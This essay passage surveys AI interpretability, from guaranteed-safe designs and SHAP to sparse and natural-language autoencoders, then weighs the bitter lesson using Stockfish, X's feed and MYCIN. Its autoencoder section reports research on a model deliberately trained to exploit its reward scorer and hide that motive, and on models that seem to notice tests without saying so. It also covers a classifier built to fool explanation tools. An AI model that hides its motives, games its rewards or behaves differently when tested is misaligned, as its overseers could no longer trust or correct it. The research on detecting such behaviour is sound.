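Other researchers would make the readable part a description of the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to designs with a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a written specification of which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier that proves a plan stays within the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. The AI that proposes the plan can be completely opaque, because people audit the world model and the specification, and software checks the proof.

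The guarantee is only as good as the world model. A proof that free buses will keep the city within its budget is worthless if the model leaves out the cost of hiring extra drivers. Without AI's help, people would find it very hard to write a model that covers everything relevant, and auditing one might be nearly as hard. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier plan along these lines, rests on several unproven hypotheses. It predicts that if one of them is false, this will become clear before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. The British government's research agency ARIA took up the approach in its Safeguarded AI program. The approach is still at the research stage, and is much closer to practical use for software and machinery, which engineers can describe precisely, than for city politics.

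Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, would have no goals in the world at all. It would generate theories that explain what people have observed, estimate how likely each theory is, and answer questions by combining them. Stuhlmüller, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its world models as interpretable and built from smaller parts, and gives one use as estimating the probability that another AI's action would cause harm. That probability is

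P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being true and puts the risk of an action at 0.1%, while a rival theory has a 10% chance and puts it at 20%. The combined risk is 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%. A guard with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though the likelier theory makes it look safe.

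People could read the theories, argue with them, and test the predictions against new observations. The neural network that proposes the theories and estimates their probabilities would stay opaque, so nobody could check by hand that the rival theory deserved 10% rather than 1%. An estimate of 1% would have let the action through. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the system.

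### The pull toward training everything together

Training a system's parts together can make the connections between them unreadable. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure this way. In the bus example, joint training might push the third component, labeled "share of new rides that replace car trips", to output whatever number made the final forecast most accurate, even if that number no longer measured the share. Their real example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. One of its three networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but because DeepMind trained all three together to win, that network need not represent anything a player would recognize.

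Some forces favor keeping the parts readable. A company can reuse a general vision component in many robots if the component passes on a standard description of objects, and that may be cheaper than training each robot's network from scratch. Stuhlmüller and Byun also imagine a system with an internal reviewer that rejects any change that would blur a component's role. They admit this would protect only the systems that had such a reviewer, and the operators would still be giving up a better score. Reppert and colleagues expected training on outcomes to "eventually crush" the readable approach on performance unless developers got much better tools for building readable systems. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that trouble with early advanced AI would persuade people to switch to readable systems for the most important uses, if those systems were good enough by then.

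## The case for explaining opaque systems afterward

Developers could also accept that training everything together gives the best score, and study the system after training. They can do this with whichever model is most capable, without reducing its performance, because they don't have to change how it learns. The explanations can also improve after the model is released. While making a system more modular requires building a new one, researchers with a better method can return to an old network's saved weights and find what earlier researchers missed.

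This may already have happened with the InceptionV1 neuron that seemed to mix cats' faces with the fronts of cars. InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Its weights haven't changed, but according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

Explaining a model afterward can also reveal things nobody thought to look for. Someone who builds a model around named concepts has to choose those concepts in advance and may leave out an important one.

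These advantages are worth little if the explanations are wrong, so most of the argument is about how faithful the methods are.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

The simplest methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. For the refused loan applicant, the formula might show that each extra $1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points, a result that holds only for similar applicants.

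Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Software called SHAP applies them to a model's inputs. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in S, usually with typical values in place of the rest. The formula averages how much input i adds over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive.

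Suppose income alone adds 40 points to an applicant's score, payment history alone adds 20, and the two together add 100. Income adds 40 if it comes first and 100 − 20 = 80 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 60. Payment history adds 20 if it comes first and 100 − 40 = 60 if it comes second, so its share is 40. The shares always sum to the total. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets to try, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

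The shares leave out how the inputs interact. In a different model, income might always add 60 points and payment history 40, which gives the same shares. But losing the payment history would lower the applicant's score by 40 points in that model and by 60 in the first. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this problem in a 2024 paper. For flexible models such as neural networks, a broad family of methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a changed input will affect the output. They found that running the model again on the changed input, as the bank did when it deleted the late payment, often works better.

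These methods also often disagree with each other. Most of the data scientists Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed in 2022 had run into such disagreements and had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe.

A dishonest lender could also exploit the altered copies, because they often look unlike any real applicant. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that used race to make predictions about real defendants but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an artificial input. LIME's explanations pointed to the harmless rule. The trick was less effective against SHAP but still often worked.

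Even so, these methods can be much better than asking a model to explain itself. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on deciding whether two records, such as those for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, described the same thing. The models also had to score how much each word or field mattered and propose a change that would reverse the answer. Across ten datasets, these self-explanations were often unstable, and the features they named often weren't the ones that drove the answer. Methods that altered the records and reran the model were far more trustworthy, but each alteration required another call to the model. Using the self-explanations to choose which alterations to try first reduced this overhead by up to a factor of ten.

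### Looking for concepts inside the network

Other methods examine a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes an input. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. If a probe can predict from the lending network's activations whether an applicant is married, the activations contain that information.

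A network may encode information without using it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who built the readable language model Steerling-8B, make this one of their main complaints about explaining models afterward. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy had demonstrated the problem in 2021, when they found that language networks encode properties their task doesn't require, even properties the researchers had scattered through the data at random. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes.

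A probe can also find only what someone has trained it to find. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a list of concepts, called features, without labels. They became popular because researchers believed that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons. An autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds the vector from that list:

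f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training chooses W, b, D and c. The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once, with a strength set by λ. (The size of D's columns has to be limited, because otherwise training could reduce the second penalty by making every f tiny and the columns larger to compensate.) A vector of 4,000 numbers might be represented as a combination of 50 features out of 100,000. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They can also test a feature by increasing its activation. When Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything.

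That experiment shows that some features affect the output, but not that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features matched in one large test. Other researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The usual summary scores often couldn't distinguish these features from those of a trained model, although some features of trained models clearly reflected learning.

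Autoencoders also lose a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's internal activations with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The original model is unaffected, but the explanation omits whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

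### Tracing how features produce an answer

A list of active features doesn't explain how the network got from one to the next. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) observed that an autoencoder feature typically combines very many neurons, so a diagram of how such features interact can become too large to follow. They instead used transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input rather than just rebuilding the activations at one point.

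Anthropic developed this into a method called circuit tracing in 2025. Researchers run a prompt through the model and replace many of its internal calculations with features that imitate them. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, discard the weak contributions, and map the rest in a diagram called an attribution graph. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered Sacramento. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method.

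Tracing circuits was slow, at least in 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for prompts of only tens of words. Gao and colleagues see a similar problem with most methods that change a network's internal parts. These methods are more faithful than methods that only observe, but it is hard to combine their many small results into an account of how the model behaves overall.

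Ideally, researchers would read the connections between features once, like a program, instead of tracing every prompt separately. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows why this is difficult even in a one-layer model. The model's strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" was to "utions", which never followed it in the training data. Other parts of the model outweighed that connection, so it had almost no effect. Useful and harmful connections appeared at every strength. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect barely changed the model's accuracy, but the remaining useful connections still outnumbered the original model's weights.

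### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which replace the long list of features with a short written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the vector.

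Neither copy can do this at first. The researchers therefore ask another Claude model to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one, and they train both copies on these guesses. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learns to use them. Together they minimize the average of

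‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. The initial training usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

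The descriptions helped find a fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected bad training data, and later found training examples in which the prompt was in English but the response was still in its original language.

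The method may also detect when a model treats a situation as a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of this 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned it. The rate was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented. But the rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers altered the relevant activations, and it generally fell or stayed level when they made the tests more realistic.

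Anthropic tested an AI auditor on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in the software that scores responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use a natural language autoencoder, and in under 3% when it had only other tools, including sparse autoencoders.

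The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 descriptions were accurate in 64% of claims about a text's theme, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details. It also describes an autoencoder trained on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, with deliberately false guesses used for the initial training. That autoencoder explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal one, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a good reconstruction. A larger model might do better, but the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is true.

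Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across nearby words and confirming them by other means. They also acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Neurons that turned out to be readable

If individual neurons are readable, researchers may not need a second model to untangle them. In 2023, OpenAI researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure. Cammarata estimates 90% for a modern model, though the models and standards differ. He attributes much of the apparent mixing of unrelated triggers to how neurons develop in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher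 who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

Other groups have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a circuit took as few neurons as autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of a Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and another model could use these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

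Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that facts are spread over many neurons, but most of the neurons involved are related to the fact. A single neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts. One neuron, for example, added the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A label based only on the texts that activated this neuron missed its connection with the name.

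*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also quotes skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's objection can hold even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because labeling every neuron doesn't explain how they combine to produce an answer.

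### Judging a method by the faults it finds

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has lowered its ambitions. In March 2025 it reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, and it moved effort away from autoencoders. That December, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team announced a "pragmatic" program. They would choose safety problems where they could measure progress, and would try simple methods first, rather than aim mainly for a near-complete account of a network.

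This is a concession that nobody is close to reading a large network the way a clerk reads the bank's points table. But it also suggests a reply to the objections above. A method that finds faults can be worth using even when many of its explanations are wrong. With the Russian replies, for example, the descriptions only had to give the researchers an idea they could check in the training data.

Neuron-based methods have passed similar tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models' neurons before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in the models. They also examined models that were supposed to have unlearned dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a developer would want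 to know before releasing the model.

The reply works less well for someone who needs to know that a model has no serious faults. Suppose half of all models had a hidden motive, and an auditor found it 15% of the time and never raised a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the chance of a hidden motive only from 50% to 46%. Ten clean audits would lower it to about 16% if their errors were independent, but audits that use the same tool will probably miss the same things. By contrast, reading the points table once is enough to confirm that it has no row for race.

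## The bitter lesson as an argument against engineered legibility

A points table that anyone can check won't stay in use for long if opaque alternatives keep improving and it doesn't. Many AI researchers expect this to happen, and they often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that the most effective AI methods have been general ones that use more and more computation, and that they have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge "by a large margin".

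Sutton's explanation is mostly economic. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as though they will always have the same amount. In that case, building in expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Sutton says that doing so always helps at first and that researchers find it satisfying. But progress then levels off, because the built-in knowledge makes the system more complicated and less able to use extra computation, and eventually a general method overtakes it. According to Sutton, two methods seem to scale without limit, which are learning and search (trying many possibilities).

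The essay's first example is chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later did better still while using even less of that knowledge. The same happened in computer vision. Sutton concluded that systems modeled on researchers' own ideas of how people think do worse in the long run.

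### The missing step

Sutton's essay doesn't mention legibility. To turn it into an argument against legible design, someone has to add a premise:

1. Methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.
2. Structure that people can read is structure that people imposed.
3. Therefore legible systems eventually lose to opaque ones.

A simple piece of mathematics seems to support the conclusion without any history. Let F be all the systems a developer could build and G the legible ones among them. Then

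lowest error in G ≥ lowest error in F

because a developer who doesn't care about legibility can still choose the best legible system. But this puts no size on the gap. On the bail and credit records that Rudin and her colleagues studied, it was close to zero. The bitter lesson adds the claim that the gap grows as computation gets cheaper, and that claim needs evidence.

### How Stockfish lost its hand-written evaluation

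Stockfish, a free chess program, provides unusually good evidence because its volunteer developers test changes over thousands of games. Its two main parts are a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation, which scores how good each position is.

Until 2020, experts wrote the evaluation by hand from chess concepts. A much simplified version might give White +1.0 for an extra pawn, −0.5 for an exposed king and +0.2 for a well-placed knight, for a total of +0.7. A player who thought the total was too high could find the term for the king and dispute its value.

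In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, a design that came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It works from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces, and it learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. In a test of 60,000 fast games that Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, where a player who is d points stronger can expect to score

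1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 93 points means scoring 63%.

The gap then widened. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, part of the project's documentation, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 points behind the network, which means the network would score about 81% against it. The network wins because it judges positions better, even though it is slower and the program typically examines about half as many positions per second when using it.

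The developers kept the old evaluation for five releases, partly because they hoped it would provide useful inputs for the network or the search, but it never did. By 2023 they used it only for quick estimates when one side was far ahead. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, deleting it weakened the program by about 2 Elo points and removed roughly a quarter of its code. The developers accepted this small loss to avoid maintaining code that hardly mattered.

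Some users regretted the removal of the hand-written evaluation. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one called the network a "blackbox" that made the program stronger but hurt its style. Another estimated that Stockfish 16 without its network was still among the top 15 or so chess programs at fast games. Such a program is far stronger than any human, and would be good enough for a player who wanted reasons for a move. The hand-written evaluation lost because Stockfish competes with other programs, and 250 points matter a great deal in that competition.

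### What survived in Stockfish

The search procedure, called alpha-beta, is still in use, and people can read it. Suppose the program has found that move A is worth at least +0.3. It then considers move B and finds a reply that leaves the program at −1.0. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −1.0, and the program can skip the other replies to B. This saves a lot of work without changing which move comes out best. Stockfish's developers have added many shortcuts that lack this guarantee, and they were still refining the search in 2026.

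Sutton's essay easily accounts for this, since search is one of its two general methods. But alpha-beta search counts against the premise that readable structure is a handicap, because people wrote it and can follow its rules, and it improves with computation. An actual run is harder to follow, since Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

Human chess knowledge has also come back through the network's inputs. In November 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, by the contributor sscg13 (2025), described new inputs for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. Volunteers spent more than half a year developing these inputs, which added about 14 Elo points in a test on one type of processor. Stockfish 18 was the first major release to include them. Stockfish 19 then removed some as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns. Sutton might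 call these short-term gains, and they didn't make the network easier to read. But they show that human help improved an unreadable part of Stockfish, even as a readable part kept up with growing computation.

### X's feed

A commercial example is the "For You" feed of the social network X, which published the feed's code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in 2026. The 2023 version ranked posts with a neural network of about 48 million parameters, which took in thousands of features and estimated the probability of ten kinds of engagement. Engineers had designed many of the features. For instance, one component could count how many of the accounts a user follows had liked another user's posts.

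X (2026) wrote in the documentation for its May 2026 version that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, now predicts what a user will do with each new post, based on what they have liked, replied to and shared.

That sounds like the bitter lesson, but the ranker X replaced was already opaque. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the 2023 code couldn't explain why a particular tweet reached a particular user, because trained models that Twitter hadn't released did the ranking. X's statement is also broader than the change it made. Lower on the same page, X limits the claim to features for judging relevance. Ordinary rules still remove duplicates and posts from blocked accounts,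 and lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. *xAI*, an engineer's review of the code (Bessi, 2026), describes some of the data that X gathers for each request as "feature engineering in disguise", including an estimate of the overlap between the accounts that the viewer and the author follow.

The final score is still a formula that people can read:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

The actions include likes, replies and shares, as well as blocks and reports, which have negative weights. In August 2026 X published the weights it uses. Copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, and for post B the chances are 5% and 1%. If a like has a weight of 1, a copied link has a weight of 40, and nothing else counts,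 A scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 and B scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The user sees B first despite being four times as likely to like A. Anyone can work out this ranking from the weights and predictions and object to it, but nobody can read the transformer to find out why it predicted a 1% chance of copying B's link.

More computation could improve the 1%, but it can't determine how much a copied link ought to count. X could let a machine tune the weights to keep people on the site longer, but X would then have chosen time on the site as the goal. Sutton's argument is about knowledge of how to do a task, so it has much less force against readable statements of what a system is for.

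X's example is also weaker evidence than Stockfish's. X says it dropped the features because this made its data pipelines and servers much simpler, and its documentation doesn't include any test of whether users got a better feed.

### Research strategy and present performance

Sutton was advising researchers on how to spend their time. His advice is compatible with a legible system being the best one available today, since he grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. A hospital choosing software for the next five years has little reason to reject a readable model because a general method might outperform it in fifteen years. The hospital can switch later if it hasn't built its other systems around the first choice.

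The essay is also only about performance at the task. Winning is nearly all that matters for a chess program, but a court may accept a small loss of accuracy in return for reasons a defendant can challenge. Cheaper computation also doesn't help much when the data limit accuracy, as they seem to in predicting reoffending. The argument is much stronger for language, images and planning, where performance has kept rising with scale.

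### When the readable structure is learned

Some legible designs use an algorithm to find the structure. With CORELS, for example, people decide that the answer must be a short list of rules, and the algorithm searches for that list. This is close to the recommendation in Sutton's essay that "our methods" should look for good approximations instead of researchers supplying them. A concept bottleneck could likewise learn its concepts from data, as long as people could understand them. Developers have begun training interpretable language models on this principle at larger scales.

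Such designs still restrict what a system can learn, and their viability depends on how the resulting disadvantage changes with scale. Suppose an opaque system's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used to train it. If a legible design has 5% more avoidable error at every scale, it needs 1.05^20, or about 2.7, times as much computation to match the opaque system. That is a large multiple, but it never grows. Now suppose the two start level, but the legible design's error falls only as C^(−0.04). When the opaque system uses 10,000 times more computation than at the start, the legible design needs 100,000 times more to match it, which is ten times what the opaque system uses. After another 10,000-fold increase, it needs a hundred times what the opaque system uses. The bitter lesson rules out legible design in this second case, but in the first a company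 or a government could decide that legibility is worth the extra computation.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture, and they still had to choose architectures and assemble and label the training examples. Brooks also thought that Moore's law was slowing and that learning everything from data would become too expensive, so researchers should compare the total cost of each solution.

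The prediction about cost has held up poorly, since companies have trained far larger systems and found them worth paying for. The point about ingenuity is still sound, but using a human idea doesn't necessarily make a network legible. A textbook can explain convolution in a page, yet the networks that use it are still opaque. Brooks's idea of total cost is more useful here, because it could include the cost of finding faults and of harm from wrong decisions. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a good standard for any built-in structure: it should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. Legible designs often rule out correct solutions too. For example, a network restricted to concepts that doctors already use can't report a sign of disease that no doctor has noticed.

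### Are language models an example?

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was less sure than many people that large language models prove him right. People often treat the models as proof because they use enormous amounts of computation, but he said they are also a way of putting a great deal of human knowledge into AI systems, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

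Human language is the most readable thing about today's models, but if Sutton is right, it may be one more human structure that helps for a while and then holds systems back. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, a step in the direction Sutton favors, but they usually apply it to models that have already learned from human text. So far the two kinds of learning have worked together.

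Language models have also improved through better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same computation. This is evidence against the crude reading of the bitter lesson, that developers only need to add computation. It is weaker evidence against Sutton's own argument, because he recommended better general methods, which include better ways to train a network.

Better algorithms could help legible designs or leave them further behind. A good idea could close a gap that would otherwise take a much larger budget to close. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, a legible design that needs 2.7 times as much computation as an opaque one is about 17 months behind, provided the same improvements work for both. They may not, because companies develop most improvements on opaque models and have no reason to check whether they work on legible ones.

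### What would refute the argument

Testing the claim that legibility always loses to scale requires a task where scale matters, such as language. Another tie on bail records wouldn't refute the claim, because extra computation doesn't help either kind of system there. Researchers would train legible and opaque systems with a range of amounts of computation, the largest at least a thousand times the smallest, and put similar effort into improving both. The claim would be wrong if the legible systems needed a constant or shrinking multiple of the opaque systems' computation to perform as well, while a steadily growing multiple would support it. The researchers would also have to check that the largest legible systems were still legible, by changing the readable parts and seeing whether the output changed as expected, because a network could match the opaque systems by doing most of its computation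 in an unreadable side channel.

Historical examples can't settle the matter by themselves. Sutton chose four fields in which general methods won, and people dispute why the usual additions, the expert systems of the 1980s and modular self-driving cars, struggled. The argument also needs a deadline, or its defenders can dismiss any successful legible system as one that hasn't lost yet. Sutton's essay suggests one, since he writes that massively more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. A legible design that kept pace with the best opaque systems for ten years would have lasted well beyond that period.

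## Why the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s lost out

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge through rules people could read. Businesses invested heavily in them, but the boom ended in the late 1980s and the approach never regained its central place in AI. The best-documented cases suggest that problems other than readability were mostly responsible, which would make the decline of expert systems weak evidence that legible designs eventually lose.

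### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN advised physicians on treating serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. A team at Stanford began work on it in 1972 and gave it several hundred rules, most of which came from specialists in infectious disease. Rule 37 amounts to this:

If

1. the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a standard laboratory stain),
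2. it is shaped like a rod,
3. it can grow with or without oxygen, and
4. the patient did not catch it in the hospital,

then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, define it as how strongly to believe the conclusion if the rule's conditions were definitely true. When they were less than certain, MYCIN multiplied the factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the program was only 0.8 certain about condition 3 and sure of the rest, Rule 37 gave 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined them as

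a + b(1 − a)

so a second rule with a strength of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

MYCIN worked backward from its goals, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule with a conclusion about identity and tried to establish that rule's conditions. Each condition became a new goal with its own rules. When the program needed a fact such as the result of a stain, it prompted the physician for it.

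The physician could respond to a question by typing WHY. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in the hospital. After the first WHY, the program displayed Rule 37, listed its first three conditions as already established, and stated that the answer would help determine the organism's category. A second WHY moved up one level and showed that Rule 3 would use the category to help determine the organism's identity. When the physician typed HOW to find out where condition 3 had come from, the program cited Rule 27, which had given 0.8 for an organism that grows with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that grows only without it. HOW also worked for facts the physician had entered, such as the stain, for which the program cited the answer to question 11.

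These explanations were faithful because the program took them from its record of the rules it had tried. Changing Rule 37 would have changed both the advice and the explanation. MYCIN was therefore legible by design, like the bank's points table, but it dealt with a much harder problem.

### The blinded test

MYCIN's advice was about as good as that of specialists. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside experts rated their prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one prescriber was a computer.

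| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most experts | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

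The best faculty member scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the test is better evidence of a tie than of a win. The treating physicians did as well as MYCIN on two measures, but they prescribed more drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Ten cases is a small sample, and choosing hard ones made disagreement among the experts more likely. But the result shows that a program made of readable rules could match specialists on at least one demanding task.

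### Why no hospital used it

No hospital used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that MYCIN's developers could have tested it in a clinic with little extra work but knew that physicians would probably reject it. A physician would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many about laboratory results that were already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most physicians were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, and the computer scientists had become more interested in fixing flaws in MYCIN's design. Active work on MYCIN ended in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its advice obsolete.

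The team avoided some of these problems with ONCOCIN, a later rule-based program for managing cancer chemotherapy. It replaced a form that physicians had been filling in by hand, and a session took five to seven minutes. A Stanford clinic began using it on a limited basis in May 1981. Evidently, a program with readable rules could reach the clinic if it fitted into the working day.

MYCIN's developers expected explanations to win physicians over. They thought physicians had rejected earlier statistical programs largely because those programs gave no reasons, though they admitted they couldn't prove this without a controlled study in a clinic. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) provided weaker evidence from a survey of 146 physicians. On a scale from −2 for unimportant to +2 for important, the ability to explain advice ranked first of 15 features, with an average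 of 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis averaged −0.45. These physicians seemed willing to accept a fallible adviser as long as it could give its reasons.

But most of the physicians surveyed were answering questions about programs they had never used. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 41% of the other physicians contacted had replied. They gave ease of learning and use an average rating of only 0.35, although the effort of using MYCIN was one of the main things that kept it out of hospitals. They ranked access at any time and place second, at 1.14, and MYCIN failed on that too. Explanation may have been necessary for physicians to accept such a program, but it wasn't enough.

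### Rules that people could read without understanding

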